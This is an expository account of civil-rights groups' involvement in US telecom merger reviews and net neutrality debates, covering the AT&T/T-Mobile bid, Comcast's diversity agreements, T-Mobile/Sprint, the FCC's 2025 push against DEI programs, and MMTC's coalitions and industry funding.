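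The foundation of Sprint, the merger's loudest corporate opponent, gave the National Urban League $100,000 in 2009, while AT&T's gave $45,000 to three of the League's local affiliates. The League still sided with AT&T. One year's grants cannot explain that choice, but a closer relationship might, since one of the League's trustees was an AT&T executive. Sprint said it had no executives on the boards of any of these groups. Rashad Robinson of ColorOfChange, which took no money from either side, blamed AT&T's long-standing relationships with such groups for their positions. The League said it had held "intensive discussions" with AT&T and with the merger's opponents before deciding, and that its concerns were jobs and broadband adoption.

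### GLAAD's reversal

GLAAD lost its president over a board member's ties to AT&T. Troup Coronado joined the board in 2008, while he was an AT&T executive in Los Angeles. He left the company around the end of 2010 but continued to work for it as a consultant, according to Metro Weekly's *Gay T & T*. In 2011 he asked several gay-rights organizations to sign a letter supporting the merger. The National Gay & Lesbian Chamber of Commerce agreed. The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force refused, although AT&T had given it $30,000 over two years, and the Human Rights Campaign turned down a similar request from AT&T.

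The Task Force had reason to be careful because in January 2010, at AT&T's request, it had sent the FCC a letter opposing net neutrality rules. It corrected its position nine days later, after finding that nobody had properly reviewed the letter. That month the FCC also received a similar letter on GLAAD's letterhead, signed with the name of GLAAD's president, Jarrett Barrios. He withdrew it, saying he had never seen it and that the signature was not his.

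Barrios did write the merger letter. He told the FCC that the gay community, like other Americans, wanted "more access, faster service, and competitive pricing," and that he believed the merger would provide them, according to The Advocate's *Questions Remain, GLAAD President Offers Resignation* (2011). After Politico reported the $50,000 grant, gay bloggers connected it to Coronado and to the disowned 2010 letter. Barrios resigned on June 18. Seven board members also left, and Coronado followed.

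In the resignation email that Towleroad (2011) published, Barrios called the claim that GLAAD had acted for a sponsor "inaccurate but effective." The board's leaders said nobody had asked him to resign. The Washington Blade's *Former AT&T lobbyist at center of GLAAD controversy resigns from Board* (2011) noted that one of those who left, Randi Weingarten, led a teachers' union that had endorsed the merger, so the departures were not simply a protest against it.

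In July GLAAD's acting president, Mike Thompson, withdrew the group's support for the merger and returned it to neutrality. He praised AT&T's record on gay rights but said GLAAD's reasons for backing the merger were "not sufficiently consistent" with its work on media portrayals, according to Towleroad's *In Letters to FCC, GLAAD Withdraws Support of AT&T/T-Mobile Merger* (2011). No other group faced comparable consequences, at least at first. Politico found no similar turmoil in the large minority organizations, although the National Urban League also had an AT&T executive on its board. The NAACP and the League could point to jobs and union protections, which had concerned them for decades. GLAAD had a weaker claim to an interest in a telephone merger, and bloggers were already watching the group.

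### Broadband against competition

Supporters made a version of the digital-divide argument. The Milwaukee Courier's *NAACP and others urge FCC to approve AT&T's acquisition of T-Mobile USA* (2011) describes a letter that the NAACP's Hilary Shelton sent with 16 other organizations. The coalition noted that Black Americans were early adopters of wireless internet but often had poor service, and argued that the merger would extend coverage, save customers money and create construction work. It also praised AT&T's record on hiring and suppliers, the usual subjects of the diversity commitments that groups negotiate during merger reviews.

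The Justice Department, joined by several states, saw a market losing one of its four national competitors. In its *Second Amended Complaint* (2011) it measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. AT&T had roughly 32 percent of wireless connections and T-Mobile about 11 percent:

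2 × 32 × 11 = 704

The Department estimated that market concentration would rise by nearly 700 points, to more than 3,100. Antitrust officials presumed that a rise of more than 200 points in a market that concentrated would increase a firm's market power.

T-Mobile was also the cheapest of the four carriers. It had just planned "Disruptive Pricing" plans for people who could not yet afford a smartphone, and expected them to save customers several hundred dollars a year compared with AT&T's and Verizon's. According to a Pew survey that King cited, Black and Latino Americans were more likely than others to own a cell phone, and often relied on it as their main way to get online. They therefore stood to benefit most from wider coverage and be hurt most by higher prices.

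### Whether AT&T needed T-Mobile to build the network

Supporters tended to overstate what AT&T was offering. Justin Nelson, president of the gay and lesbian chamber, said the deal "adds 50 million more people to broadband." FCC staff noted that AT&T already planned to bring HSPA+, a slower form of mobile broadband, to 97 percent of Americans by the end of 2012, with or without T-Mobile. AT&T was promising the last 17 percent an upgrade to LTE.

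In August 2011 AT&T's law firm accidentally posted a confidential letter on the FCC's website. It put the cost of extending LTE from 80 to 97 percent of the population at $3.8 billion, according to AppleInsider's *Leaked AT&T filing shows full LTE coverage would cost additional $3.8B*. That was about a tenth of the price of T-Mobile, or about $69 for each of the 55 million people who would gain coverage. AT&T could afford this, but the letter also supported its claim that it had no plans to spend the money without the merger. Senior managers had concluded that 80 percent was "the most that could be justified" unless costs fell, as Stop the Cap!'s *Welcome to AT&T's Document Dump* (2011) reported. The FCC asked why the merger would change that conclusion. Hesse (2011), a senior counsel at the agency, noted in a letter to AT&T's lawyer that the company had not quantified the difference.

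The Justice Department sued to block the merger on August 31. In November, when the FCC's chairman moved to send the deal to a hearing, the companies withdrew their application, and the agency released its staff's analysis. According to the trade publication TWICE, the staff thought AT&T would extend LTE even without the merger, because Verizon had promised to reach 97 percent and AT&T had always introduced new technology throughout its territory. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC report criticizes AT&T bid to take over T-Mobile* reported that the staff also found "no dispute" that the merger would reduce the number of direct jobs at AT&T. That finding undercut the groups' other main argument.

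Cicconi called the LTE prediction speculation that ignored sworn declarations. TelecomLead's *AT&T response to FCC staff report* says he also accused the staff of inconsistency for thinking competition was strong enough to force billions of dollars of rural investment, but too fragile in the cities to survive the merger. The two views are compatible if AT&T needed rural coverage to match Verizon's national advertising, regardless of what it earned from rural customers.

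AT&T gave up the purchase on December 19, 2011. Less than a year later it raised its LTE target from 250 million people to 300 million by the end of 2014, The Next Web (2012) reported. The new target was 96 percent of the population, according to Washburn's *AT&T Expands on Wireless Plans for Project Velocity IP Rollout*. AT&T (2014) announced that it had reached the target months early. The merger plan had allowed six years after approval to reach 97 percent.

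By then AT&T was buying other spectrum and no longer needed $39 billion to buy T-Mobile. The groups that wrote in the spring of 2011 could not have known this, but they could have read Sprint's objection, in its *Petition to Deny* (2011), filed on May 31, that the benefits AT&T claimed were "illusory." The National Urban League and the National Action Network came closest to allowing for that objection. In their joint filing of June 20, they offered to change their position if "clear and convincing evidence" undermined their assumptions.

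## Diversity commitments negotiated during merger reviews

In December 2010, six months before they wrote to the FCC about AT&T's merger, the National Urban League and the National Action Network made a more formal exchange with Comcast, the country's largest cable operator. They and the NAACP signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) in which Comcast made promises on hiring, suppliers and programming. Comcast wanted the FCC's permission to take control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC and Telemundo broadcast networks, cable channels such as CNBC, and a film studio. The groups' leaders then described the agreement in a letter to the FCC. The Los Angeles Times' *Comcast-NBC deal gets backing of NAACP and other civil rights groups* (2010) treated the letter as an endorsement.

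### Negotiating and filing the agreements

Comcast applied to the FCC in January 2010 and negotiated separately with Latino, Asian American and African American organizations. The Latino groups reached an agreement first, on June 25. Alex Nogales, who led the National Hispanic Media Coalition, explained in La Prensa's *Comcast’s Contract With Latinos* that he accepted an invitation to meet Comcast's chief executive because Comcast had scored 50 points out of 100 for diversity, while NBCUniversal's parent, General Electric, had scored 30. He then joined a team of six Latino leaders who bargained with the company for several months. Nogales called the result "a positive first step" but no "silver bullet" against the ills of media consolidation, according to Next TV's *Comcast to Add Latino Representation Post-NBCU*.

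The Asian American Justice Center led the talks with Comcast for five Asian American groups. Next TV's *Comcast Strikes Diversity Deal With Asian-American Groups* reported that, the day before the company announced its agreement with them, the groups urged the FCC to approve Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal. Comcast filed all three memoranda of understanding with the FCC, the last on December 17, 2010, and the Commission approved the purchase on January 18, 2011.

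### What Comcast promised

The FCC printed the agreements in an appendix to its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2011). They follow one template and cover the same five subjects: corporate governance, hiring, suppliers, programming and philanthropy. The promises on board seats and television channels were the most definite.

| Groups | Main signatories | Seat on Comcast's board | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
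| Latino | LULAC, National Council of La Raza, National Hispanic Media Coalition | A Latino director within two years | Four channels that Latinos run or substantially own, within six years |
| Asian American | Asian American Justice Center, Japanese American Citizens League, Organization of Chinese Americans | "Best efforts" to fill a future opening with an Asian American | One channel in six more markets with many Asian American viewers, within 18 months |
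| African American | NAACP, National Urban League, National Action Network | None | Four channels that African Americans substantially own, within eight years |

Comcast promised to include at least one person of color among the candidates for every job at vice-president level or above, but it set no numerical targets for hiring. In the two later agreements, it also tied part of its senior managers' bonuses to diversity initiatives.

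On suppliers, Comcast undertook to "strive" to match the share of minority-owned businesses in the communities it served. In 2009 it had spent $627 million with diverse suppliers, or 11.9 percent of its purchases, which implies total purchases of about $5.3 billion. It had spent $84 million with African American-owned businesses:

84 / 5,270 ≈ 1.6 percent

The company also pledged $20 million for a venture capital fund for minority entrepreneurs and $7 million for advertising in minority-owned media. In a separate list of commitments, it offered to raise its giving to minority-led and minority-serving institutions by 10 percent a year for three years, an increase of about a third in all. Some of the commitments could benefit the signatories directly, such as Comcast's promise to publicize the work of the NAACP, the League and the National Action Network in advertisements and public service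 announcements. In turn, the groups agreed to look for ways to support the growth of Comcast's business in their communities.

To oversee these commitments, Comcast set up nine-member advisory councils for the Latino, Asian American and African American communities. Each council had seats for the signatories, but Comcast had "complete discretion" over appointments. Its chief executive would attend one of the councils' two joint meetings a year. The company would give the councils annual figures on its workforce, suppliers and giving, under a non-disclosure agreement and for internal discussion only.

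### What the FCC made binding

The parties to the two December agreements wrote that their promises were binding but would not be conditions of the FCC's approval. The FCC can enforce its own conditions, but a group must complain or sue if a company breaks a private promise. Seeking more protection, Nogales's coalition asked the FCC in September 2010 to require Comcast to keep its agreement. Representative Maxine Waters of California asked the agency to make the companies file the agreements as amendments to their application, according to her office's *Congresswoman Waters Files Comments with FCC Regarding Comcast-NBC Merger* (2010).

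The FCC turned four programming commitments into conditions of the merger. Comcast had to add ten independent channels within eight years. It also had to launch another channel on Telemundo's stations, start a weekly Spanish-language business program and offer more Telemundo programs on demand. The condition on independent channels left out Comcast's promise that minorities would own or run eight of the ten. The Commission declined to set quotas for minority-produced programming, partly because of the First Amendment.

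The FCC kept even more distance from the hiring promises. It wrote that employment practices were unrelated to the transaction and were a matter for other agencies. It noted Comcast's commitments with approval but added that its analysis did not depend on them, "especially in light of constitutional considerations." A federal appeals court had struck down the FCC's equal-employment rules for broadcasters in 1998.

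Mignon Clyburn, a commissioner who voted for the deal, gave the agreements more weight. She thought they would keep the company "honest" and promised to watch with a "large megaphone in hand" in case Comcast ignored them, though this threat was political and carried no legal penalty.

In its original application, Comcast offered to add two independent channels a year for three years, or six in all. Its agreement with Latino groups raised the total to ten but gave the company eight years to add them. Comcast also added the promise of minority ownership during the negotiations.

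### Whether Comcast kept its promises

As far as outsiders can tell, Comcast kept the promises that had a specific number and deadline. In 2011 it appointed Eduardo Mestre, a Cuban-born investment banker, to its board. Its new channels included Aspire, founded by the former basketball player Magic Johnson, and Revolt, founded by the musician Sean Combs. It launched two more Black-owned channels, Afro and Cleo TV, in January 2019, as the eight-year period ended.

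The vaguer promises are much harder to check, because the annual figures went to the councils in confidence. Comcast told the FCC that it would publish a diversity progress report, but companies decide what goes into such reports. Smith and Abreu (2018), in *Memorandum of understandings promise nothing*, concluded that the increase in Latino representation that Comcast had promised "has not come to pass," and that such voluntary agreements need federal oversight to work. This is a critics' assessment and covers only the Latino agreement, but it is consistent with the terms, under which neither the FCC nor the public could check whether Comcast kept its promises.

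### Bargaining for members or a side payment

The groups described the agreements as ordinary bargaining. In National Action Network's *Civil rights groups sign ground breaking agreement with Comcast and NBC Universal*, Al Sharpton called the African American MOU a template for making fairness part of a company's business plan. This view has more support than critics usually allow. Minority groups had been pressing television companies about hiring for years, and NBC had signed an earlier agreement with a coalition of them in 2000. The FCC believed it could not order most of what they wanted, so a private agreement was the only way to get it. A merger review was also one of the few times when Comcast needed their goodwill.

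The opposing view is that Comcast won the groups' support with benefits unrelated to the merger's main dangers. The FCC found that a combined company could raise the price of NBCUniversal's programs to rival cable and satellite services and hold back online video. Those harms would affect viewers of every race, including the groups' members. The groups bargained over jobs, contracts and channels, and left the competition issues to rival distributors and consumer advocates. Because most of the promises depended on the deal closing, the agreements also gave the groups a stake in its approval.

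The Greenlining Institute, which Bank of America's foundation had funded, refused to sign an agreement and petitioned against Comcast's deal. It asked that African American, Asian American and Latino directors be elected within six months, but the FCC declined to require that. Refusing to sign therefore did not produce better terms for minorities, at least on the board.

Comcast made its most valuable commitment to poor families outside the MOUs. Under pressure from Clyburn, the company agreed to offer about 2.5 million low-income households internet service for less than $10 a month and a computer for less than $150, and the FCC made the offer a condition of the merger. Her success suggests that a regulator with a vote could obtain help with household bills as well as diversity commitments. The groups had less leverage than she did, and none of their three agreements set a price for internet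 service.

I think the groups struck a real bargain on issues they cared about, and Comcast got their endorsement of a merger whose harms the bargain did not address.

 

### Byron Allen's lawsuit

Byron Allen, a Black media owner whose company Entertainment Studios produced several cable channels, opposed the deal in 2010. His company and a coalition of Black media owners told the FCC that ten new channels were too few, and the coalition accused Comcast of discriminating against African American-owned programming. The agreements let Comcast choose the new channels, and it did not choose Allen's.

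In February 2015, while the FCC was reviewing Comcast's bid for Time Warner Cable, Entertainment Studios and the National Association of African American-Owned Media sued Comcast for $20 billion. Comcast abandoned the bid that April. The plaintiffs sued under an 1866 civil-rights law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. They also named the NAACP, the National Urban League, the National Action Network and Sharpton as defendants, calling the 2010 agreement a sham that covered up discrimination. They alleged that Comcast had bought the groups' support with donations, but no court found that it had.

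By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Comcast was the only remaining defendant, and the dispute was over the standard of proof. An appeals court had let the suit proceed on the theory that race only had to be one factor in Comcast's refusal. In *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the justices unanimously rejected that theory and required plaintiffs to show that the company would have acted differently if race had played no part. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Comcast had discriminated. The parties settled in June 2020, and Comcast agreed to carry three of Allen's channels.

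Comcast said it had turned the channels down because of weak demand, limited capacity and a preference for news and sports. In 2011, the FCC's economists had found another possible reason. They compared how often Comcast and other distributors carried four Comcast-owned channels. Comcast carried them more often, but the gap was smaller where satellite and telephone companies had more customers. If Comcast had favored its channels only because that was efficient, competition should not have narrowed the gap. The economists concluded that Comcast was trying to weaken rival channels. That finding supports Allen's complaint that independent owners struggled to get on Comcast's systems. It would not have helped him prove racial discrimination under the Court's standard, since a white-owned independent channel would have faced the same obstacle.

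The case also bears on the groups' independence. Although the NAACP had an agreement with Comcast, it publicly criticized the company in 2019 for asking the Court to narrow the 1866 law, a central civil-rights issue.

### T-Mobile and Sprint

T-Mobile used the same method when it bought Sprint, a merger that reduced the national wireless carriers from four to three. On October 15, 2019, the National Urban League, the National Action Network, LULAC, UnidosUS and two Asian American organizations announced an MOU with T-Mobile that covered governance, hiring, suppliers and service for low-income customers, according to the League's *Civil Rights Groups Sign Groundbreaking Diversity Agreement with T-Mobile US* (2019). T-Mobile put its investment at $25 million. MMTC (2019), the intermediary group that had worked on minority ownership for decades, praised the agreement the same week.

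The FCC voted to approve the merger that same week, and its chairman had announced his support in May, so the MOU probably did little to persuade the agency. T-Mobile still had to win over a group of state attorneys general who were suing to block the deal. Nevada's attorney general, Aaron Ford, left that group in November after securing commitments on jobs and on opportunities for minorities and women, according to his office's *Attorney General Ford Negotiates Settlement for T-Mobile-Sprint Merger Prioritizing Nevada Jobs* (2019).

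Stop the Cap (2019) called the MOU a quid pro quo and pointed out that its section on philanthropy did not rule out payments to the groups that signed. T-Mobile had made its diversity commitments conditional on the merger. Geoffrey Starks, an FCC commissioner who voted against the merger, praised the commitments but thought T-Mobile should honor them even if the states blocked the deal, according to Multichannel News' *Starks Praises Diversity Agreement, But Still Opposes T-Mobile-Sprint Merger*.

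In California, where the utilities commission also reviewed the merger, some groups used memoranda of understanding to settle objections. The California Emerging Technology Fund, which promotes internet access for poor households, raised concerns about customers who rely on smartphones to get online. It then reached an agreement with T-Mobile, and the merging companies asked the commission to add the agreement to the record (T-Mobile and Sprint, 2019), as companies in earlier mergers had done.

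T-Mobile signed another California agreement with the National Diversity Coalition. In October the National Diversity Coalition (2019) wrote to the Justice Department to support the merger. The Greenlining Institute (2019), which did not sign, dismissed T-Mobile's testimony on diversity as "a scant few pages." It argued that the merger would harm communities of color at least as much as others, and that the commission should reject the deal unless its benefits outweighed those harms.

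### The FCC's reversal in 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders against what he called illegal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. Brendan Carr, the new chairman of the FCC, then used merger reviews to press companies to end such programs. He opened an investigation of Comcast and NBCUniversal in February. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he also began investigating Verizon that month and said the investigation could affect its purchase of Frontier, a broadband provider.

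Verizon conceded in a May 15 letter to Carr, saying it would eliminate jobs focused on DEI, drop diversity targets from its hiring plans and remove DEI from its training, according to Total Telecom. The changes would extend to Frontier. The FCC approved the $20 billion deal the next day. Its staff made the decision without a commission vote, and Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, condemned it as a "backroom deal," according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon–Frontier Merger* (2025).

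T-Mobile had already ended some of its diversity goals in late March, a day before the FCC approved its purchase of the fiber operator Lumos, according to Michigan Public's *Verizon ends DEI policies to get FCC's blessing* (2025). On July 8, it told Carr that it was ending all its DEI programs, would have no staff working on them and would change its supplier-diversity commitments, Fortune (2025) reported. At the time, it was seeking approval to buy most of U.S. Cellular's wireless business and the internet provider Metronet, and the FCC approved both deals within days. Before the agency approved Skydance's merger with Paramount later in July, Skydance promised to have no DEI programs there. AT&T made a similar commitment in December while it waited for permission to buy spectrum from U.S. Cellular.

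T-Mobile's July letter addressed hiring and suppliers, as its 2019 promises had, though more than five years had passed since the Sprint merger closed. The six groups had no FCC condition to invoke. Some of the older commitments had stronger backing in state law. California's General Order 156 sets supplier-diversity rules for utilities, and Verizon told the state's regulators that it could comply with them without breaking its commitments to Carr.

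In 2011 the FCC held that workforce diversity was unrelated to a media merger. Two Republican commissioners, Robert McDowell and Meredith Attwell Baker, complained that the agency was using license transfers to extract concessions unrelated to the deal. Carr later used the same broad public-interest power to get companies to cut back their diversity programs.

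## Coalitions against net neutrality rules

Groups that sided with the telephone and cable companies against net neutrality rules argued that the rules would hurt the communities the groups represent. The intermediary group MMTC wrote much of that argument and collected the signatures. A company that needs approval for a merger can offer civil-rights organizations something in return for their support, but there was no such deal to sign here because the FCC was writing rules for a whole industry.

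Net neutrality rules are meant to keep all internet traffic on equal terms, usually by forbidding providers to block websites, slow them down ("throttling") or speed up sites that pay ("paid prioritization"). The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) power to impose such rules depends on how broadband is classified under the Communications Act of 1934. Title II covers telecommunications services such as the telephone, whose providers are common carriers that must serve everyone on reasonable terms and may face price regulation. Title I covers information services, over which the FCC has little power, and the agency placed broadband there in the 2000s. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not impose a common carrier's duties on companies it had not classified as common carriers. Strong rules therefore required the FCC to move broadband to Title II,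 a step known as reclassification. The alternative was to base weaker rules on Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires the FCC to encourage the spread of advanced networks.

### Sixteen organizations in 2010

The FCC proposed formal net neutrality rules in October 2009. MMTC's founder, David Honig, responded in January on behalf of sixteen groups, among them LULAC, the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the National Black Caucus of State Legislators. MMTC's *Comments of the National Organizations* (2010) reported that 63 percent of American adults had broadband at home, but only 46 percent of African Americans and 40 percent of Hispanic Americans. The groups supported an open internet in principle but objected mainly to the nondiscrimination rule, which would have stopped providers from charging websites for faster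 delivery. Honig argued that if websites did not share the cost of new networks, households would have to pay all of it, and many poor families could not afford to.

He cited analysts who expected payments from websites to cut home bills by $5 to $10 a month, or about $3 billion to $6 billion a year in all. A $5 discount, by their estimate, would bring 14.3 million more homes online. The lower total implies that about 50 million homes already subscribed:

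3.012 billion / (5 × 12) ≈ 50 million

A $5 discount would therefore have had to raise subscriptions by more than a quarter, a very large response to a small saving. Providers would also have had to pass the websites' money on to customers.

More broadly, Honig compared net neutrality rules to New Deal labor laws. Those laws did not mention race, but several covered industrial workers and left out farm and domestic workers, many of whom were Black. The gap in unemployment between Black and white Americans then widened. He feared that rules designed for people already online would do similar damage, and he wanted supporters of each rule to prove that it would not harm minorities. He also suggested that the FCC consider extending the rules to search engines, because Google, one of the main companies lobbying for net neutrality, handled 71 percent of US searches and could make small minority-owned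 businesses hard to find.

Later in 2010, MMTC told the FCC on behalf of two dozen groups that it accepted five of the six proposed principles but not nondiscrimination. It said the internet's "shaming culture" could discipline providers without "draconian" penalties, according to Next TV's *MMTC*. Next TV's *Minority Coalition Backs Applying Net Regs to Wireless* reported that the National Hispanic Media Coalition (NHMC), which had negotiated with Comcast that summer, drafted comments for a rival group of minority organizations that wanted the rules to cover wireless service too. In December the FCC banned blocking, but it banned unreasonable discrimination only on wired connections.

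### How MMTC gathered signatures

MMTC acts as a free law firm on FCC matters for groups such as the NAACP, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A group without a telecom lawyer can join a filing that MMTC has already researched and written. James Rucker, who then ran ColorOfChange, called Honig "the nerve center" of the civil-rights groups' activity. Cheryl Leanza, who co-chaired the media task force of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said, speaking for herself, that some organizations took Honig's advice without knowing its consequences.

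In MMTC's *Comments of the National Multicultural Organizations* (2017), fourteen groups described themselves as "representing millions of constituents," although a footnote attributed the views only to the organizations as institutions. The corresponding footnote in the 2010 filing stated explicitly that the comments did not reflect the views of members. A signature on such a filing shows that an organization's leaders agreed to it, but not whether they consulted its members.

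The Hispanic Technology and Telecommunications Partnership (HTTP), a coalition of Latino organizations, signed MMTC's filings in 2010 and 2017. In 2014 Martin Chávez, a former mayor of Albuquerque, worked with HTTP to bring Latino groups into the campaign against Title II, and he hosted an event on Capitol Hill that June. The Nation reported that he also worked for the Ibarra Strategy Group, one of Verizon's lobbying firms. NHMC's president, Alex Nogales, called HTTP "nothing more than an industry front-group." Chávez's job was a paid link between Verizon's lobbyists and one of HTTP's most visible advocates, but it does not show that Verizon created or controlled HTTP, whose members include long-established organizations.

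### Title II and the 2015 court brief

In January 2014 the judges in *Verizon v. FCC* threw out the bans on blocking and discrimination. The FCC's new chairman, Tom Wheeler, first proposed to replace them with weaker rules under Section 706. Public pressure for Title II grew, and on July 18 MMTC and 44 other organizations urged him to keep to his original plan. They wrote that reclassification under Title II would "harm communities of color," according to Next TV's *Rainbow PUSH, MMTC*. The NAACP, LULAC, the National Urban League, the National Action Network and the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation sent a separate letter with the same message. Next TV's *Diversity Groups Push Back On Title II Reclassification* reported that cable operators applauded.

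MMTC's position had changed since 2010. It now wanted a presumption against paid prioritization, which it had previously defended as a way to lower household bills. It also proposed a complaints process, which it told senators was modeled on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the law against job discrimination. These proposals went further than Comcast's. David Cohen, Comcast's executive vice president, argued in a blog post that the FCC should permit paid prioritization unless a deal was anticompetitive. Marc Morial, the National Urban League's president, made much the same argument in a column in The Hill a month later, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Cohen sat on the League's board, and the Comcast Foundation, which he headed, had given the League and its affiliates almost $2 million in 2012 and 2013. The League said that no donor had influenced its position.

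In February 2015 the FCC applied Title II to broadband and banned blocking, throttling and paid prioritization. Broadband companies sued, and MMTC supported them in its *Brief Amicus Curiae of Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council* (2015). MMTC relied on the administrative law rule that an agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important part of a problem. It argued that the FCC had discussed the needs of people with disabilities but not the effect of Title II on people of color, rural residents and the poor.

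The Open Internet Civil Rights Coalition (2015), which included NHMC, the Center for Media Justice and Presente.org, replied that the FCC had considered people of color and low-income consumers. The agency had found that these groups were more likely to rely on a phone for internet access, and it had extended the rules to wireless partly for that reason. The coalition's lawyer, Andrew Schwartzman, sat on MMTC's board and had recused himself from its work on the case.

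Schwartzman also disputed the idea that Section 706 could replace Title II. MMTC had called for a ban on blocking, but the *Verizon* judges had already held that such a ban was a common carrier's duty and was unlawful without Title II. He had the better argument on that point. The judges had left room under Section 706 for looser standards, such as a ban on "commercially unreasonable" deals, so MMTC's presumption against paid prioritization might have survived in some form, but strict rules against blocking and discrimination would not have.

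### The 2017 repeal

President Trump's FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, took over in January 2017 and wanted to undo Title II. In February MMTC organized a letter from the NAACP, the National Urban League, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, OCA (an Asian American civil-rights group) and others, asking Congress to write net neutrality into law and so avoid "the jurisdictional and classification problems that plagued the last FCC." Techdirt's *Comcast, AT&T Are Paying Minority Groups To Support Killing Net Neutrality* printed the text and argued that a Congress receiving so much telecom money would produce a law full of loopholes. Supporters of strong rules could have agreed with most of the letter, and The Nation had listed one signatory, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, among the supporters of net neutrality in 2014. But the call for legislation also helped Pai, because it presented Title II as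 a problem.

That July, the fourteen groups asked the FCC to return broadband to Title I but to keep enforceable rules under Section 706. Pai's draft order also gave up Section 706, leaving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police the industry. Honig and James Winston, the president of the National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters (NABOB), objected in meetings with four of the five commissioners and an aide to the fifth. MMTC and NABOB's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017) supported the repeal of Title II but warned that nobody had ever tried to enforce net neutrality through the FTC, which had received more than 3.1 million complaints of all kinds in 2016. The two groups wanted the FCC to keep Section 706 in reserve and to declare "digital redlining," the refusal to build good networks in poor or minority neighborhoods, unacceptable.

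On December 14 the FCC ended Title II regulation of broadband and concluded that Section 706 gave it no power to make rules. MMTC got the change that it and the broadband companies wanted, but not the enforceable protections it had asked for in return.

### Telecom money and the reply to it

The Center for Public Integrity counted at least $725,000 in contributions and sponsorships to MMTC from opponents of net neutrality between 2009 and 2011. The donors included Verizon, Time Warner and the cable industry's trade association. Verizon gave $40,000 directly in 2009 and spent at least $160,000 sponsoring MMTC's conferences from 2010 to 2013. Comcast spent at least $375,000 on MMTC events between 2009 and 2013. According to The Intercept's *Civil Rights Groups, Funded by Telecoms, Back Donald Trump’s Plan*, Comcast and AT&T each paid $100,000 to sponsor MMTC's 2017 summit, held in the same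 week as the joint letter to Congress, and Charter and Verizon gave $75,000 each.

Honig told the Center that a nonprofit's most valuable asset is its integrity. He told HuffPost that the telecom money was not essential, that MMTC had donors on both sides and that it opposed the providers on other issues. In Roll Call's *Veteran Civil Rights Lawyer Challenged Over Media Diversity Role* (2013), he said that media and telecom donations were a small part of the budget and that fees for brokering station sales brought in much more. But The Intercept put the share from industry-sponsored events at about a third in earlier years. The brokerage fees came from broadcasters, which also had business before the FCC, though not usually about net neutrality.

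MMTC's requests for a presumption against paid prioritization and for action on redlining suggest that it was not simply repeating its donors' views. Its change of position between 2010 and 2014 is weaker evidence of independence, because the providers changed their position too. By 2014 they faced the threat of Title II and had come to prefer Section 706. Schwartzman, who knew MMTC from the inside and argued against it in court, thought Honig "misguided rather than improperly influenced" on some telecom issues.

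Other signatories also had telecom donors. AT&T gave LULAC $1.5 million in 2006 for technology centers, and Verizon gave it $1 million in 2008 for children's literacy. LULAC's executive director, Brent Wilkes, denied that the companies had pressured the organization.

NHMC's experience suggests that a group could lose money by supporting net neutrality. Its general counsel, Jessica González, told the Center for Public Integrity that Verizon stopped all donations to the group after NHMC came out for net neutrality in 2009. Nogales gave HuffPost a similar account, but dated NHMC's call for stronger rules to 2010. He said Verizon's officials also stopped returning his calls, and that taking a position on net neutrality had been "the end of the relationship." Verizon did not address his account. It said it chose groups for the integrity of their mission and the quality of their programs and leadership,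 and that many of the groups it supported disagreed with it on some issues.

Verizon had given NHMC only $15,000 over several years, so losing the money did little damage. The episode matters more as a signal to organizations that received hundreds of thousands of dollars. The account comes from only one side, however. Comcast also opposed strict rules, but it kept funding NHMC, and Nogales kept his seat on the company's diversity council.

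### The organizations that supported Title II

MMTC's opponents included NHMC, ColorOfChange, the Center for Media Justice, Presente.org and 18MillionRising, which organizes Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. In September 2014 they and their allies filed thousands of comments from individuals and grassroots groups. Free Press' *New Generation of Civil Rights Leaders Call on FCC* (2014) presented them as the successors to the older organizations. They could also match MMTC's list of signatures, as the Open Internet Civil Rights Coalition named 48 other supporters of a joint filing for Title II. It called these supporters civil-rights groups, though they included film producers and a veterans' organization.

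The coalition supporting net neutrality argued that people of color had the most to lose if providers could favor some sites over others. Few owned television stations or newspapers, and the internet let them reach an audience without a large company's permission. The coalition cited Ruth Livier, a Mexican American actress and writer who bypassed traditional media companies with a bilingual web series. She told an FCC commissioner that an executive at one such company had at first doubted whether anyone would want her story. She became the first writer to join the Writers Guild of America West solely through digital work. The coalition also cited a study by MIT's Center for Civic Media on the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager shot in Florida in 2012. Early coverage was limited and local, and soon seemed to fade. The story drew national attention only after Black-oriented websites,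 activists and celebrities spread it along with an online petition.

These examples show the value of an internet that was mostly open before 2015, when no Title II rules existed, but not that providers would have blocked a petition or a web series. The coalition had better evidence that providers had interfered with particular uses of a phone. AT&T had blocked Apple's FaceTime video calls, and Verizon had tried to stop customers from sharing a phone's connection with a laptop until the FCC intervened. People who depended on a phone for internet access had no wired connection to fall back on.

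The two sides also disagreed about how openness affects the digital divide. As McMurria (2016) recounts, the FCC expected its rules to help by encouraging more diverse content and services, which would make people more likely to pay for broadband. MMTC thought the divide would close faster if companies had more reason to build networks.

### Whether the rules reduced investment

MMTC's digital-divide argument depends on three claims: that net neutrality rules, or Title II, make companies invest less in their networks; that lower investment slows construction; and that slower construction does the most harm to Black, Latino and poor households because they are the least connected.

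In 2010 Honig applied the investment claim to the rules themselves. He pointed to a wireless license auction whose C Block came with conditions resembling net neutrality. Verizon paid 76 cents per megahertz per person covered for C Block licenses, while AT&T paid $2.68 for licenses without the conditions. The difference may reflect what bidders thought the conditions would cost them, but the C Block licenses also covered much larger regions, which fewer companies could afford. A company that pays less for a license also has more money to build with.

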